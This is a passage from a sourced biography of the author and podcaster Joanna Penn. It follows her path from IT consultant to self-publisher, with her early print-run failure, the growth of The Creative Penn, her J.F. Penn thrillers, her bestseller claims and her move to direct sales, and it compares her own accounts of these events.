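# Joanna Penn's career from IT consultant to independent author and podcaster

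## Corporate work and a first self-published book, up to 2008

Joanna Penn is a British writer who publishes guides for authors under her own name and thrillers, other fiction and memoir as J.F. Penn. She is best known for The Creative Penn, a website and podcast about writing and self-publishing, and as an early advocate of self-publishing as a business. Penn says she has sold over a million books and that the podcast has been downloaded over 10 million times.

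### Oxford, consulting and the Pacific

Penn entered Mansfield College, Oxford, in 1994 to study theology. In *From First Book To A Multi-Six-Figure Writing Business*, Penn (2018) calls the degree a Masters. But she was working by 1997, so it was probably the usual three-year bachelor's degree, which Oxford graduates can later convert to an MA without further study.

Consultancies and banks recruited heavily at Oxford, and Penn joined Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) to pay off her student loan. Penn (2015) told an interviewer that on her first day the firm assigned her to learn SAP, software that large companies use to run their finances and operations. She had no background in technology or accounting. She ended up specialising in accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers' invoices, and spent the late 1990s in Europe installing such systems and working on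 the millennium bug.

Penn usually says her corporate career lasted 13 years. The period from 1997 to her final resignation in September 2011 is closer to 14 years and includes several gaps, so the figure is approximate. In *How To Enjoy Your Job…Or Find A New One*, she says it took her three years to get sick of the work and another ten to escape.

Penn took her first break from corporate work in 2000. In 1999 she had sailed from Fiji to Vanuatu on a tall ship, the Soren Larsen, her first visit to the South Pacific and her first time sailing out of sight of land. Penn (2026) describes the voyage as one of three trips that shaped her life and says it helped her decide to leave Britain. Nine months after the voyage, she set off for Australia. In her resignation post, Penn (2011) recalled swearing never to do consulting again, then running out of money and going back, a cycle that "repeated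 itself a number of times". From Australia she went on to New Zealand, where she took citizenship, married and divorced. She moved back to Britain in 2011.

Between contracts she tried other ways of making a living. With her first husband she ran a scuba diving company at the Poor Knights, islands off northern New Zealand. They had to hire a boat and pay for crew, insurance and fuel, and in bad weather they refunded the customers but still paid the staff, as she explained in Author Hour's *Joanna Penn* (2017). An online travel itinerary service also failed. So did property investment, which lost her money and bored her because she did not care about the price of paint. She took a second degree, in psychology, with the idea of retraining as a clinical psychologist, but decided against it.

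In an interview recorded in November 2010, Penn (2011) said she had once given up her job and sold her house to pursue writing. With no income and, in her words, "basically no clue", she went back to work and stopped writing for about three years. When she tried again, she kept her job.

Penn was well paid as a consultant but disliked the work. She has put her pay at six figures, without naming the currency, and she talks of "golden handcuffs", a salary so good that leaving seems impossible once there is a mortgage to pay. In Rainmaker.FM's *How Joanna Penn Designed the Lifestyle (and Career) of Her Dreams*, a 2016 interview, she said that clients would replace a system a year after she had installed it, so nothing she made lasted. She is an introvert, and at one point she worked in an open-plan department of about 400 people, where she had frequent migraines. By her own account, she was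 crying most days and felt guilty about it, because she had the house and the career that her mother approved of.

### A book about changing careers

Penn has linked her decision to write to turning 30, which she did in 2005. *My Author Timeline* lists a post called "50 at 50" under March 2025, she gave her age as 35 in the November 2010 interview, and she told another podcast that she had "hit 30" by 2005 or 2006 (Penn, 2022). In Indie Author Magazine's *Joanna Penn Shares Lessons Learned on the Path to a Creative Career*, she instead dates the birthday to 2007, when she was about 32 and already working on the book. She seems to have confused the year she turned 30 with the year she acted on her decision.

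Penn met her second husband, Jonathan, in 2006 and followed him to Brisbane, where she went straight back into consulting. According to Bickerton's *Q&A with Joanna Penn of The Creative Penn, Author and Entrepreneur*, however, she was already living in the city in 2005. One contract was for an Australian rail company, and she says she began reading a lot of self-help during that job.

The book she mentions most often is Jack Canfield's *The Success Principles*, whose first principle is to take full responsibility for one's life. Penn took this to mean that she had ended up in accounts payable through her own small decisions and could leave the same way. Following Canfield's advice on affirmations, she wrote "I am creative. I am an author" on a card and kept it in her wallet. She did not believe either statement, and it took her about six months to say them aloud.

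She also stopped trying for promotion, did only what the job required, and dropped to four days a week, giving up a fifth of her salary for a day to write.

Penn had not found a job she enjoyed, so she drew on about a hundred self-help books and audio courses rather than her own experience. She condensed them into the advice she wanted for herself and addressed it to other unhappy IT workers. She expected the book to lead to paid speaking, and pictured herself as a quieter, British version of the American motivational speaker Tony Robbins. *How to Enjoy Your Job or Find a New One* came out in April 2008.

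### Self-publishing in 2008

In traditional publishing, a company pays to produce and distribute a book, acquires rights to it, and pays the author a royalty, a share of the income from each sale. Most large publishers expect authors to submit their work through an agent. In self-publishing, the author pays for production, keeps the rights and receives the sales income.

Penn tried traditional publishing only briefly, approaching one agent and getting a short refusal. She told the personal-finance podcast ChooseFI that she then worked out how long the process would take. Finding an agent would take six months to a year and getting into bookshops at least as long again, and she would still have to do the publicity herself. She had a finished manuscript and did not want to wait.

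Self-publishing had a bad reputation. People called it "vanity press", a term for firms that make money from authors' fees rather than from readers, and Penn remembers that many believed it would damage a writer's career. The term "indie author", for someone who self-publishes by choice and runs the work as a business, was new. Professional speakers, the group she hoped to join, were more accepting because many of them printed their own books to sell at their talks.

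Ebooks were little help to someone in Brisbane. Amazon launched its e-reader, the Kindle, in the United States in 2007, but didn't release an international model until October 2009, when Penn was one of the first people in Australia to get one (Penn, 2013). Amazon's service for uploading Kindle books, now called Kindle Direct Publishing, was at first open only to American authors. Penn recalls Smashwords, an ebook publishing site, as the only option for everyone else, and few people were buying ebooks anyway.

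With print-on-demand, a company stores a book's files and prints a copy only when a customer orders one, so the author holds no stock. The technology was already available when Penn published, although it was young and had its own stigma. In later interviews she has sometimes said that it did not really exist then. In Publetariat's *2009* (2009), an author recalled that two standard guides to self-publishing had warned against print-on-demand in 2002 because each copy cost too much and looked cheap. The article said that by April 2009 the prejudice remained even though the difference in quality had gone. In July 2008, Sean McManus (2008) described how he had published a novel through Lulu, one of the main print-on-demand companies. The simpler explanation for Penn not using print-on-demand is that she had not yet come across it. The Creative Penn (2012) dates an old photograph of her with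 her boxes to the time "before I discovered print on demand".

### Two thousand copies

Penn had 2,000 copies printed and delivered to her house. A photograph shows her standing beside them, looking delighted. It was taken either two days or three hours before she realised she had no way to sell them; her accounts differ.

Penn has never published a full account of what the book cost her, beyond "thousands of dollars". But in a post she wrote after doing her tax return in July 2009, Penn (2009) estimated that even a print run of 500 copies would cost $3,000 to $5,000 upfront, plus freight, or $6 to $10 a book. Her next two books, published through print-on-demand, had cost her under $100 to set up, apart from editing. She also paid for a press release service, a review from the trade magazine Kirkus, a place in an anthology built around a famous name, and a service that promised to link her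 book to strong sellers on Amazon. She also says an unnamed author services company ripped her off.

By the end of 2008 she had also put the book on Amazon.com through Lulu, without having to print copies in advance, store them or post them. In *What is Print-on-Demand and why should I do it?*, Penn (2008) reported earning US$4.03 a copy before 40% American withholding tax, which applied because she lived abroad. She said this left about $2.90, but a 40% deduction would leave $2.42.

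Penn also lost her job in 2008, when her employer laid off several hundred people in her department during the financial crisis. She found another job quickly, but she has often given the layoff as the reason she never wants to depend on one company for all her income. The layoff very probably came after her first book, although the Introvert Biz Growth Podcast (2017) put it first and presented the book as her response. She published the book in April 2008, the worst of the crisis came that autumn, and her own timeline has no layoff before the book. She has not given the month of the layoff, so the exact order within 2008 is an inference. She was already writing by 2007, so the layoff does not explain why she started, but it may explain why she was so determined to earn money from several sources.

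Penn's publicity for the book came late but went well. Over Christmas 2008 she sent copies and a press release to selected journalists. On 13 January 2009 she appeared on *A Current Affair*, a national television programme, in an item prompted by a campaign advertising a "dream job" on an Australian island. The producers wanted someone to tell viewers how to improve the jobs they already had. MX, a free commuter paper in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, gave her half a page, and she also got radio coverage.

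Hardly anyone bought the book. Penn's most specific figure is about 100 copies, which she gave to ChooseFI and repeated in an anniversary post by The Creative Penn (2019). In 2011 she wrote that she had sold "literally, a few", and she told the blogger Yaro Starak, in *Creative Writer Breaks Free From A Job She Hated, Starts A Blog*, that after the television appearance she "didn't sell a single copy". These are her own recollections, and no outside sales record confirms them, but they are consistent with what happened to the stock. Some of it was still in boxes around the house in mid-2009, and she later sent most of the print run to landfill or for pulping.

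Penn's posts from the time show that she started The Creative Penn, her third attempt at a blog, in December 2008, about six weeks before she went on television. She usually tells the story as a lesson about the media, saying she turned to the internet because national coverage sold nothing. Poor sales during 2008 may have pushed her online, but the failure of the broadcast cannot have, because it came later. Penn (2011), in *Guest Post*, also says publishers turned the book down despite the television coverage, but she had published it herself nine months before that coverage. The morning after the broadcast, Penn (2009), in *Book Promotion*, called it a great start to the year and planned to pitch to television more often. She decided that four or five months of traditional publicity had been useless only after she had seen the sales.

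Penn explains the result by saying that the book was not in bookshops and that there were no online sales. The first reason is convincing, but the second needs qualifying. The Lulu edition was already on Amazon.com, although an Australian viewer would have had to find it there and order it from the United States. The television item was also not about her book. Penn noticed this herself and advised other authors that such appearances are for helping the journalist with a story, not for selling.

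She concluded that authors should not pay for a print run unless they already have a way to distribute it, and that print-on-demand should be the default for a first book. She also decided that Australia, with about 20 million people, was too small a market for an unknown writer, and that she would have to learn to reach American readers online. She came to think the book's title was terrible because it did not match what people typed into a search engine. She rewrote the book and reissued it in 2012 as *Career Change*, and five years later she said it was still selling.

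## Starting The Creative Penn and leaving the day job, 2008 to 2011

### A third website

Penn published the first post on TheCreativePenn.com on 8 December 2008. Her first blog had been about *How to Enjoy Your Job* and her second about money and investing. On the site's fifteenth anniversary, she recalled that she gave up both when she ran out of things to write. She told Starak that the first had bored her "silly".

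She thought of the new name, The Creative Penn, on her commute. It played on her surname and did not tie her to one subject. Within a year she was writing a thriller, which would have looked odd on a site about careers, but The Creative Penn could cover self-publishing and then fiction without changing its address. She has since advised authors against naming their main website after a book.

Penn credits the idea of a personal brand to Yaro Starak, a blogger who sold a course called Blog Mastermind. In a 2015 interview, she told him that she had found him after her television appearance, while searching for ways to sell online, but the site already had its name by then. Penn (2009) had already named Starak and another blogger, Darren Rowse, in *NaNoWriMo Roundup of the Experience* as people whose methods she had paid to learn.

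Starak gave away a guide, the Blog Profits Blueprint, to get readers onto his email list, and sold them courses. Penn copied this closely. She told Starak that her free guide, the Author 2.0 Blueprint, started at about seven pages, but told Writer's Edit it was five. By 2015 it had grown to 92. He also taught her to write "pillar" articles, useful enough to bring in readers from search engines for years, and she lost interest in posts that rounded up other people's work.

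She had much of this in place by April 2009. In BubbleCow's *Interview with the Creative Penn* (2009), she offered a free workbook and a free marketing plan, mentioned two more books on writing and selling books, and announced a set of online classes for that May. In later interviews she dated her first course to 2008, but the BubbleCow interview suggests 2009 is more likely. Buyers paid through a cheap sales service called E-junkie and received a PDF with a web address and a password. She also advised American authors over Skype for $99 an hour, ran workshops in a hired library room, and received speaking invitations through the blog.

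Penn received her first payment, a $1.67 commission from Amazon for sending it a customer, within a month of the blog's launch, according to The Tilt, a publication for people who run businesses based on online content. She posted every two days but had almost no visitors for six months. She told Starak that it took about a year to make a couple of thousand dollars in total.

### A speakerphone and an MP3 recorder

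The Creative Penn podcast began on 15 March 2009. Penn recorded the first episode in the spare room of her house in Ipswich, a town west of Brisbane. According to The Creative Penn (2019), she phoned Rachael Bermingham on a landline, switched on the speakerphone and held an MP3 recorder beside it. Bermingham had co-written *4 Ingredients*, a self-published Australian cookbook that had sold millions of copies. Penn edited the recording herself and uploaded it to a blog she later called "pretty ugly".

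In Timber.fm's *A Voice for Writing a Voice for Podcasting*, Penn says she aims to empower authors "to take control of their writing career". She gives more commercial reasons in her tenth-anniversary post, where she says she wanted speaking work and a way to sell her books and courses. Starak had a podcast, and Penn had bought things from people she listened to, so she knew audio could sell. Few authors were podcasting. She was also "deeply lonely" in Ipswich, and an interview gave her a reason to phone a writer in the United States. Guests often linked to their episodes, which brought visitors and helped the site rise in search results.

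For about six months Penn's podcast had no listeners. By the hundredth episode, in July 2011, it had about 2,500 downloads a month. In that episode Penn (2011) said she was still nervous before every call, with a racing heart and a dry mouth.

### Four days for the employer, three for herself

The best evidence of how Penn fitted this around a job is an interview she gave in November 2010, while she was still doing both. She was a contractor at a large company in Brisbane, paid only for the four days a week she worked. She spent most of the other three days on The Creative Penn. She said she scheduled her time in her diary, with a set day for videos and Sundays for the novel. She had no television, barely drank and seldom went out.

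In 2010 Penn said she couldn't give up sleep but could easily give up television, and she didn't mention early starts. Years later she told ChooseFI that she used to get up at 5 a.m. to write, worked on the podcast and blog in the evenings, and ran workshops at weekends. Both accounts separate writing from marketing, and they may describe different periods.

Because her day job paid the bills, she could also turn down most of the offers that came through the site and work towards earning 80% of her income from books and digital products, which she could make once and sell repeatedly, and 20% from speaking. She had just returned from Bali, where she had given her first talk to writers outside Australia. She said she was making money online, but not enough to pay all her bills. At one point the workload left her so exhausted that she found an interview with a guest about resilience useful for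 herself.

### From "Mandala" to *Pentecost*

Penn had wanted to write a novel for years but measured herself against Umberto Eco's *The Name of the Rose*, a literary novel about murders in a medieval monastery. Dan Brown's thrillers showed her that a writer could use religious history in more popular fiction. In 2009 she interviewed Tom Evans about writer's block and told him she had never had it. He asked why, then, she wasn't writing fiction. Another guest, the podcaster Mur Lafferty, told her that a first draft was allowed to be bad.

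She began that November with National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), an annual challenge to write 50,000 words of a new story in 30 days. Nobody had to read the result. Penn moved house halfway through, and her job became busier. On 27 November, Penn (2009) reported that she was struggling and had 20,033 words, and she stopped at that total.

Penn learned that she needed an outline while writing the draft, a "parapsychological thriller" with the working title "Mandala". She signed up for a year-long novel course at the Queensland Writers Centre and began analyzing published thrillers to see how they worked. By spring 2010 she had written 40,000 words. In October the manuscript was 70,000 words long, and she was preparing to rewrite it (Penn, 2010).

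By then she had renamed it *Pentecost*. It is a conspiracy thriller, which The Creative Penn placed somewhere between the styles of James Rollins, Matthew Reilly and Dan Brown. The heroine, Morgan, lives in Oxford. The story draws on early Christian history and features several European churches. Penn was in Brisbane, so she spent hours looking at photographs of Europe on Flickr. She planned the book as the first in a series called ARKANE.

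Penn blogged about writing and self-publishing the novel, including her bad dialogue, a trip to research shooting guns and a crisis of confidence just before the manuscript went to her editor. In October 2010 she posted several cover designs by Joel Friedlander, and more than 500 people voted on them. The Displaced Nation (2011), a blog for expatriates, independently reported that she had live-blogged the process. The posts gave her material for the site and publicity for the book, though she later realised that many of her readers were writers with no interest in her fiction.

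Penn published *Pentecost* in print and as an ebook on 7 February 2011, and reissued it in 2015 as *Stone of Fire*. Penn (2011) reported in March that it had sold 683 copies by the end of February, 133 of them in print. That was several times what her first book had sold. Sales grew after the launch, and she attributed this growth to reviews and Amazon's algorithms. On 19 August she counted 10,025 copies sold on Amazon's American and British sites. More than 98% were Kindle ebooks, so she had sold at most about 200 in print, most of them in the first three weeks.

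She earned little from them. The ebook cost 99 cents, a price she said she had set to find readers for the series. Amazon paid authors 35% on ebooks that cheap, so 10,000 copies would have brought in about $3,500 over six months. But according to The Creative Penn, she could now see from the figures that several books, each selling thousands of copies a month, would add up to a living, and for the first time she thought she might manage it herself.

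### Britain first, then the resignation

Penn moved back to Britain before she resigned. She announced the move on 8 April in *What The Concept Of Home Means For Writers* (Penn, 2011), flew out of Brisbane on 20 May, and resigned on 12 September.

Penn moved back to England expecting to work a day job, not to become a full-time writer. In *On Leaving Australia To Return Home To England* (Penn, 2011), written on the day of her flight, she said she was ready to work in London again and had "opportunities for the day job". She and her husband would live in London or Oxford, depending on where that job was. Her writing also influenced the decision, because she wanted to be near the places in her novels and disliked being called an Australian author.

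Some later accounts are unclear about the order of events. In Starak's summary of his interview with her, the couple quit their jobs and left Australia. ChooseFI correctly reports that Penn returned, started another job in London, was miserable again and then left. According to a guest post published on 19 August 2011, Penn was still an IT consultant four days a week and "slowly transitioning" into full-time writing.

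Penn left her job sooner than she had planned. She told a reader under her resignation post that she had expected to need another 18 months, "but I just couldn't do it anymore!" Sales of *Pentecost* probably helped, since they had passed 10,000 copies less than a month earlier. She told another reader that she would not have quit with only one novel, but that she also had a business she could expand.

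### Living on $1,000 a month

Penn has told several interviewers that the business was bringing in about $1,000 a month when she quit, from book sales, courses, consulting, speaking and affiliate commissions. She published no figure at the time, so this one relies on her memory, but it fits what she wrote closer to the event. In November 2010 her online income did not cover her bills, and in *Lessons Learned From 2 Years As A Fulltime Author Entrepreneur*, Penn (2013) wrote that it was "a small income" when she left.

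She was giving up a six-figure salary. In *Joanna Penn Talks About Taking a Leap* (Stewart, 2012), she calls it a "high six-figure income", which is probably a slip or an exaggeration. She has said that her business first reached six figures in 2015, and The Tilt reports that it overtook her old salary that year, so her salary was probably not far above 100,000. Even so, $12,000 a year was only about an eighth of her old salary, ignoring currency differences.

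Penn had once assumed she would need to earn $100,000 a year from the business before she could leave her job. Instead, she cut what she and her husband spent. In Australia they had a four-bedroom house, an investment property, a car and a motorbike. They sold the properties, paid off their debts and moved into a one-bedroom flat in London, with no car.

Penn had given up most of her possessions before she decided to resign. In April 2011 she told a reader that she was selling everything because she had already paid to ship her belongings from Britain to New Zealand and then to Australia, and the house was empty by the day she flew. In the ChooseFI interview, she instead presents this downsizing as a plan she put to her husband once she was unhappy in the London job. She may well have sold the properties later, as she says.

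She also had savings, which she described only as "a cushion" in her resignation post. She told Starak it was six months' income, and told ChooseFI it was six months to a year. She was the main earner, and she gives no figure for her husband's income, so it is hard to tell how long the couple could have managed without her salary.

They agreed on a six-month trial, based on her income projections. If she missed her financial targets, she would go back to corporate work. This was much safer than her earlier attempt, when she had no income. She now had some money coming in and far lower costs, and with 13 years' experience of financial software she could reasonably expect to find another contract.

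Penn has sometimes explained her resignation by saying that she had several sources of income. These gave her something to build on, but $1,000 a month would not have replaced her salary or paid for her life in Brisbane. Her savings and the smaller flat gave her time to increase that income. A year later, Penn (2012) reported in *Lessons Learned From 1 Year As A Fulltime Author Entrepreneur* that she had met her six-month targets and had not gone back to a day job.

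## Building a full-time business under two names, 2011 to 2021

### Joanna Penn and J.F. Penn

When Penn became a full-time author, she had one novel and a website for writers, and she published everything under one name. In January 2014 she began publishing fiction as J.F. Penn, with a separate website, and kept the name Joanna Penn for her guides. She explained her reasons in a blog post that she has since revised (Penn, 2014).

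She used two names mainly because her thrillers and her books for writers had different readers. She hadn't expected to write fiction when she started The Creative Penn, so the site had attracted writers, and she puts the overlap between its audience and her fiction readers at "maybe 5%". With two names she could have two author pages in each online shop, and someone browsing her thrillers would not find a book about marketing among them. In *One Author, Many Faces*, from the Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi), a membership organisation for self-publishing writers, she said the split also helps the shops' algorithms show her books to the right people. If the same customers buy a marketing guide and a thriller, a shop's software is likely to recommend the thriller to other people who want marketing advice.

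Her other reason was gender. After her first two novels, some readers who knew her as the smiling woman on her website told her that her fiction was "masculine" and were surprised by how much action it had. She used initials so that people would not judge a book before reading it.

The split made a lot of extra work. Penn had to find an audience for JFPenn.com from scratch, and ended up with two email lists, two email addresses, two sets of business cards and two official photographs, one smiling and one brooding. The Creative Penn is red, white and cheerful, while the fiction site is black and grey. She tried running two Twitter accounts but gave up. She advises authors to stick to one name if they can. She thinks someone writing thrillers and romance could probably manage with one, but that an author of children's books and erotica needs two websites.

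In 2017 and 2018 she also published three love stories under a third name, Penny Appleton, beginning with *Love, Second Time Around*. Penn (2018) reported that they did not earn enough to justify the time, and warned against starting a new name in a new genre without much marketing. J.F. Penn, by contrast, had started with several novels and some readers.

In the 2014 post, Penn called fiction her primary goal and expected it to overtake the income from The Creative Penn. But Penn (2023) told her podcast audience that she had put the Joanna Penn brand first for 15 years. By her count, she had still sold over half a million books by then under her fiction name, J.F. Penn, mostly in English and mostly in the United States and Britain.

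### Thrillers, crime and fantasy

*Pentecost* began the ARKANE series, which had reached 13 books by 2026. Its heroes, Morgan Sierra and Jake Timber, are agents who chase religious relics and ancient powers around the world. In the eighth book, *Destroyer of Worlds*, they must find the scattered pieces of a sculpture before an enemy can use it as a weapon at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. The search takes them to the slums of Mumbai, the temples of Kolkata, the Taj Mahal and Rwanda. Penn says readers describe the series as "Dan Brown meets Lara Croft".

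Penn usually starts a novel with a place. She first went to India in 2006 and saw a statue of Shiva Nataraja, the god as destroyer of worlds, in a Delhi museum. She returned in 2013 and cycled through the south, and Penn (2017) said that many of her experiences on those trips went into the novel. The first trip had already given her the opening of *Pentecost*, set on the burning ghats of Varanasi, the riverside steps where Hindus cremate their dead. She had seen the ghats herself, but she researched the European churches in *Pentecost* from photographs.

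Religion is a theme in most of this work. Penn studied theology but follows no particular faith, and she told a reader that she loves to include a sense of the spiritual in her fiction. In her post about the two names, she lists her other themes as psychology, the supernatural, violence and death. In early 2013 she wrote a set of short stories based on Dante's *Inferno* for a contest that the ebook company Kobo ran to promote Dan Brown's novel of the same name. She later sold them as *A Thousand Fiendish Angels*.

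Penn moved into crime fiction with *Desecration*, published in November 2013. It is the first book in the Brooke and Daniel trilogy, which she completed with *Delirium* and *Deviance*. *The Creative Penn (Joanna Penn)*, her profile in the Alliance of Independent Authors' members' directory, instead lists a "London Psychic" mystery series, apparently the same books under another name. Penn calls the books psychological crime thrillers and quotes readers who described them as a cross between Stephen King and P.D. James. She also says *Desecration* entered Amazon's American crime bestseller list alongside Michael Connelly. Amazon updates those category charts constantly, so a place on one can reflect a single day of strong sales.

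The Mapwalker books are fantasy adventures. *Map of Shadows* came out in December 2017, and the following month Penn finished a screenplay, which she said that summer was not yet saleable. She was publishing quickly by this time: *Destroyer of Worlds* was her twelfth novel, and she had begun her first only in 2009.

### Guides for authors

The guides came out alongside the novels. In the year to mid-2018, Penn published a third edition of *How to Market a Book*, *How to Write Non-Fiction*, and *The Healthy Writer*, which she wrote with a doctor, Euan Lawson. On a podcast for the Alliance of Independent Authors, she said *The Healthy Writer* had done "incredibly well" among authors, especially for its material on burnout and stress, and that her own health had improved as a result of the book.

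She gave away much of her advice. She offered a free guide on her site to writing, publishing, marketing and making a living. The January 2022 edition, Penn's *Author 2.0 Blueprint* (2022), includes a seven-step method for writing a novel. In Brand Architect's *How to Be An Author Entrepreneur* (2014), she told authors to decide what success means to them, to treat fiction as a long-term effort, and to write another book if they had only one.

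In the same period, Penn advised authors to always make their email list their highest marketing priority. An author who can email thousands of readers on release day does not have to wait for a shop to promote the book. Penn also recommended box sets, which are several books sold together as one product. A single author could compile three novels into one ebook file and pay a designer for a cover. Authors who combined their books first had to agree on whose account would receive the money, who would pay for advertising, and how to divide the promotion. They also had to check whether being in the set would bar a book from other offers.

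### A New York Times bestseller

Penn's claim to be a *New York Times* bestselling author is based on one of these joint box sets, *Deadly Dozen*. It contained ten novels and two long novellas by twelve mystery and thriller writers, who called themselves The Twelve. Penn contributed *One Day in Budapest*, a conspiracy thriller. The set cost 99 cents, while the books cost $46.65 if bought separately.

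On 13 March 2014, Penn announced in *Deadly Dozen Hits The New York Times Bestseller List* (2014) that the *Deadly Dozen* set had reached number 13 on the *New York Times* list for fiction ebooks and number 19 for print and ebooks combined. It was also number 42 on the *USA Today* list. She later added that it had spent two weeks on the *New York Times* list and six on the *USA Today* list. She says in her timeline that the set sold over 100,000 copies in the few weeks it was available. The positions and sales total are Penn's own figures.

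The authors planned for the bestseller lists from the start. Most of them knew one another through International Thriller Writers, a professional association, and they organised the campaign in a private Facebook group with a coordinator, Phoenix Sullivan of Steel Magnolia Press. Penn (2014) explained that even 200,000 sales would not have been enough if they were all on Amazon, so the set also had to sell through Apple, Kobo and Barnes & Noble's Nook. At the urging of another contributor, Diane Capri, each author wrote to their own email list and the group spread the promotion over a longer period, rather than concentrating it to reach number one on Amazon.

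Years later a reader asked Penn how much she had paid for her place in the set. She replied that she had paid nothing to join, although all the authors paid towards advertising, and that the practice of selling places began afterwards. She told authors not to pay to be in a box set.

They can't have made much money from it directly. At Amazon's 35% royalty rate for 99-cent ebooks, 100,000 copies would have earned the twelve about $35,000, or less than $3,000 each, before advertising costs. They gained new readers and a phrase that each could put on every later book.

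Penn's use of the phrase is accurate, and contributors to such sets commonly do the same. But it is weak evidence of demand for her own work, because buyers paid less than a dollar for a bundle of twelve books, and nobody can tell how many of them wanted or read hers.

The second bestseller claim is a better measure. Penn had already made a box set of the first three ARKANE novels by March 2014, priced at $5.99 and at first sold only on Amazon, and she wrote then that she was keen to reach the lists by herself. Penn, in *My Author Timeline*, says the set got onto the *USA Today* list in August 2016. Every book in it was hers. She gives no position or sales figure for it, however, and it did not make the *New York Times* list, so that title still depends entirely on *Deadly Dozen*. (She also dates the three novels to 2012 and 2013, although *Pentecost* came out in 2011.)

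### Three honours

The Bookseller's *Hospital Club names its publishing stars* confirms that Penn won a place in the 2013 h.Club100, an annual list from the Hospital Club, a London members' club for the creative industries. Her biographies from this period describe her as one of *The Guardian*'s top 100 creative professionals of 2013, but the newspaper did not choose her. The club ran the list that year with the Guardian Culture Professionals Network. Industry experts submitted a longlist, from which 29 names in each of ten categories went forward, along with one nominated by the public. The ten with the most public votes in each category made the final hundred.

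In *Winner*, Penn (2013) recalled that her rivals in publishing and writing included J.K. Rowling and Iain Banks, and that she had not thought she had a chance. The public vote probably favoured someone who had spent five years building an online audience of writers. She valued the result because she believed the industry would not have considered a self-published author in earlier years. She has a point, since an expert panel had to approve her for the ballot before the public could vote.

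In 2017 *Destroyer of Worlds* was a finalist for best ebook original in the International Thriller Writers' awards. The association's *Past Nominees and Winners* lists the novel as one of five nominees and J.F. Penn as its publisher. James Scott Bell's *Romeo's Way* won, according to the crime fiction blog The Rap Sheet (2017).

Penn wrote about this nomination with more feeling than about any other honour of the decade. People kept telling her that she succeeded because she was good at marketing, and she wanted other thriller writers to say that she could tell a story. She also wanted the trophy on her shelf. Most of the association's members were traditionally published, and she had joined by submitting her sales data and evidence of her books' professional quality. The ebook category was friendlier to self-published authors than the association as a whole, since at least one other nominee,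 Sean Black, also published his own work. Still, unlike either of the bestseller lists, the nomination was a judgement of one novel by people in the genre.

Digital Book World, an American publishing conference, named Penn Publishing Commentator of the Year on 2 October 2018. The organiser's press release, *2018 DBW Award Winners* (Metrock, 2018), confirms the award, which recognised her podcast and commentary rather than her books. This was the awards programme's first year, according to *Digital Book World 2018 Awards Finalists Announced* (Sugarpulp, 2018). The programme had 51 categories and no established reputation, but the award showed that people in the wider publishing business knew her work.

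### From $1,000 a month to multi-six figures

Penn always had income besides book sales. The Creative Penn made money from online courses, her guides, speaking fees, podcast sponsorship and affiliate fees, which are commissions companies paid when people bought their products through her links. The fiction site made money only from novels. She said openly that she ran the blog and podcast as a business, to attract visitors and pay her bills.

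Some of these sources overlapped. For example, Kobo sold her books, and its self-publishing service, Kobo Writing Life, sponsored her podcast. She therefore had a commercial interest in several of the companies she discussed when advising authors where to publish, although she generally told them to use more than one shop.

The business grew from $1,000 a month in 2011. Penn says it reached six figures a year in August 2015 and multi-six figures, meaning at least 200,000, in April 2016. She does not state the currency for either milestone. She describes both as money "from my writing", but they cover the whole business, including speaking and income from the blog.

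Her income may have doubled in eight months, as a literal reading suggests, or it may have grown less, because "six figures" covers anything from 100,000 upwards and she could have been well past that in August. The company's financial year ends in April, so the later date may simply be when she added up a full year. Either way, her income grew at least eightfold within four years of 2011, ignoring currency differences.

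By April 2017 she was claiming a six-figure income from books alone. In a sales breakdown published that May, Penn (2017) said she had set up an imprint, Curl Up Press, partly to look into licensing foreign rights, where a publisher abroad pays for permission to translate or sell a book.

There is little outside confirmation of Penn's income. The Alliance of Independent Authors has named her among indie authors who have "comfortably exceeded six-figure turnovers", but it gives no amount, and she is one of its advisers. She also took home less than the turnover, because the company paid for editing, design, advertising and freelancers, and employed her husband from October 2015 to September 2020.

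### Where the book money came from

From 2017 Penn published breakdowns of her book income in percentages rather than totals. They cover the company's financial year, from May to April. The Creative Penn's *Author Earnings* (2019) explains that they count money received in her bank account, not copies sold. A spring sale through a retailer that pays late can therefore count towards the following year, which affects comparisons between retailers. A 99-cent ebook also adds very little to the figures compared with a full-price audiobook.

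In the 2021 breakdown of her book income, Penn (2021) reported that Amazon's share was still big but falling. Direct sales of ebooks and audiobooks from her own site had grown from 1% to 6%, and Findaway, which distributes audiobooks to many shops and libraries, had gone from less than 1% to 5%. The comparison seems to be with 2019, since she lists no breakdown for 2020.

Together, these two sources had grown from under 2% of her book income to 11%. Because she published only percentages, not amounts, it is unclear whether her income from Amazon had fallen or had just grown more slowly than the rest.

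By format, audiobooks had increased again and print had shrunk, even though she was counting hardbacks and large-print editions for the first time. Penn thought audio was taking sales from her print non-fiction, not from her ebooks. In 2018 she had written that she read two to four novels a week on her Kindle, but listened only to non-fiction and bought only non-fiction in print. If her readers did the same, an audiobook of a guide would compete with the paperback but not with her thrillers. The year to April 2021 also fell entirely within the pandemic, which may have affected how people bought books.

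Seven years after Penn predicted that fiction would take over, the division between Joanna Penn and J.F. Penn had barely changed. Growth was coming from audio and direct sales to readers, and she said she wanted to keep focusing on direct sales.

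## Direct sales, AI and her present role, 2022 to 2026

### Two shops with no stock

Penn opened CreativePennBooks.com, an online shop for her guides, in July 2022, and JFPennBooks.com, for her fiction and memoir, in June 2023. Both run on Shopify, a service for building online shops. BookVault prints her books on demand and posts them to customers. BookFunnel, which also sponsors her podcast, delivers the ebooks and audiobooks. Penn had previously tried keeping 2,000 books in her house. In The Creative Penn (2025), she wrote admiringly of indie authors who ship orders from their own warehouses, but said she preferred the freedom of having no stock.

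When Penn sells direct, she keeps more of the price than she would through a retailer, and she gets paid sooner, since retailers can take months to pay. She also gets the customer's details, which retailers don't share with authors, so the next sale costs her less to make.

By September 2025 she was making "far more money away from Amazon" than on it. She gave no amounts and didn't say whether she was counting only books, so this is hard to compare with her 2021 breakdown.

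### *Pilgrimage* and Kickstarter

Kickstarter is a website where people pledge money towards a creative project in return for rewards, such as a special edition of a book. It takes 5% and pays the creator about two weeks after the campaign closes. Penn backed projects for almost a decade before launching her own.

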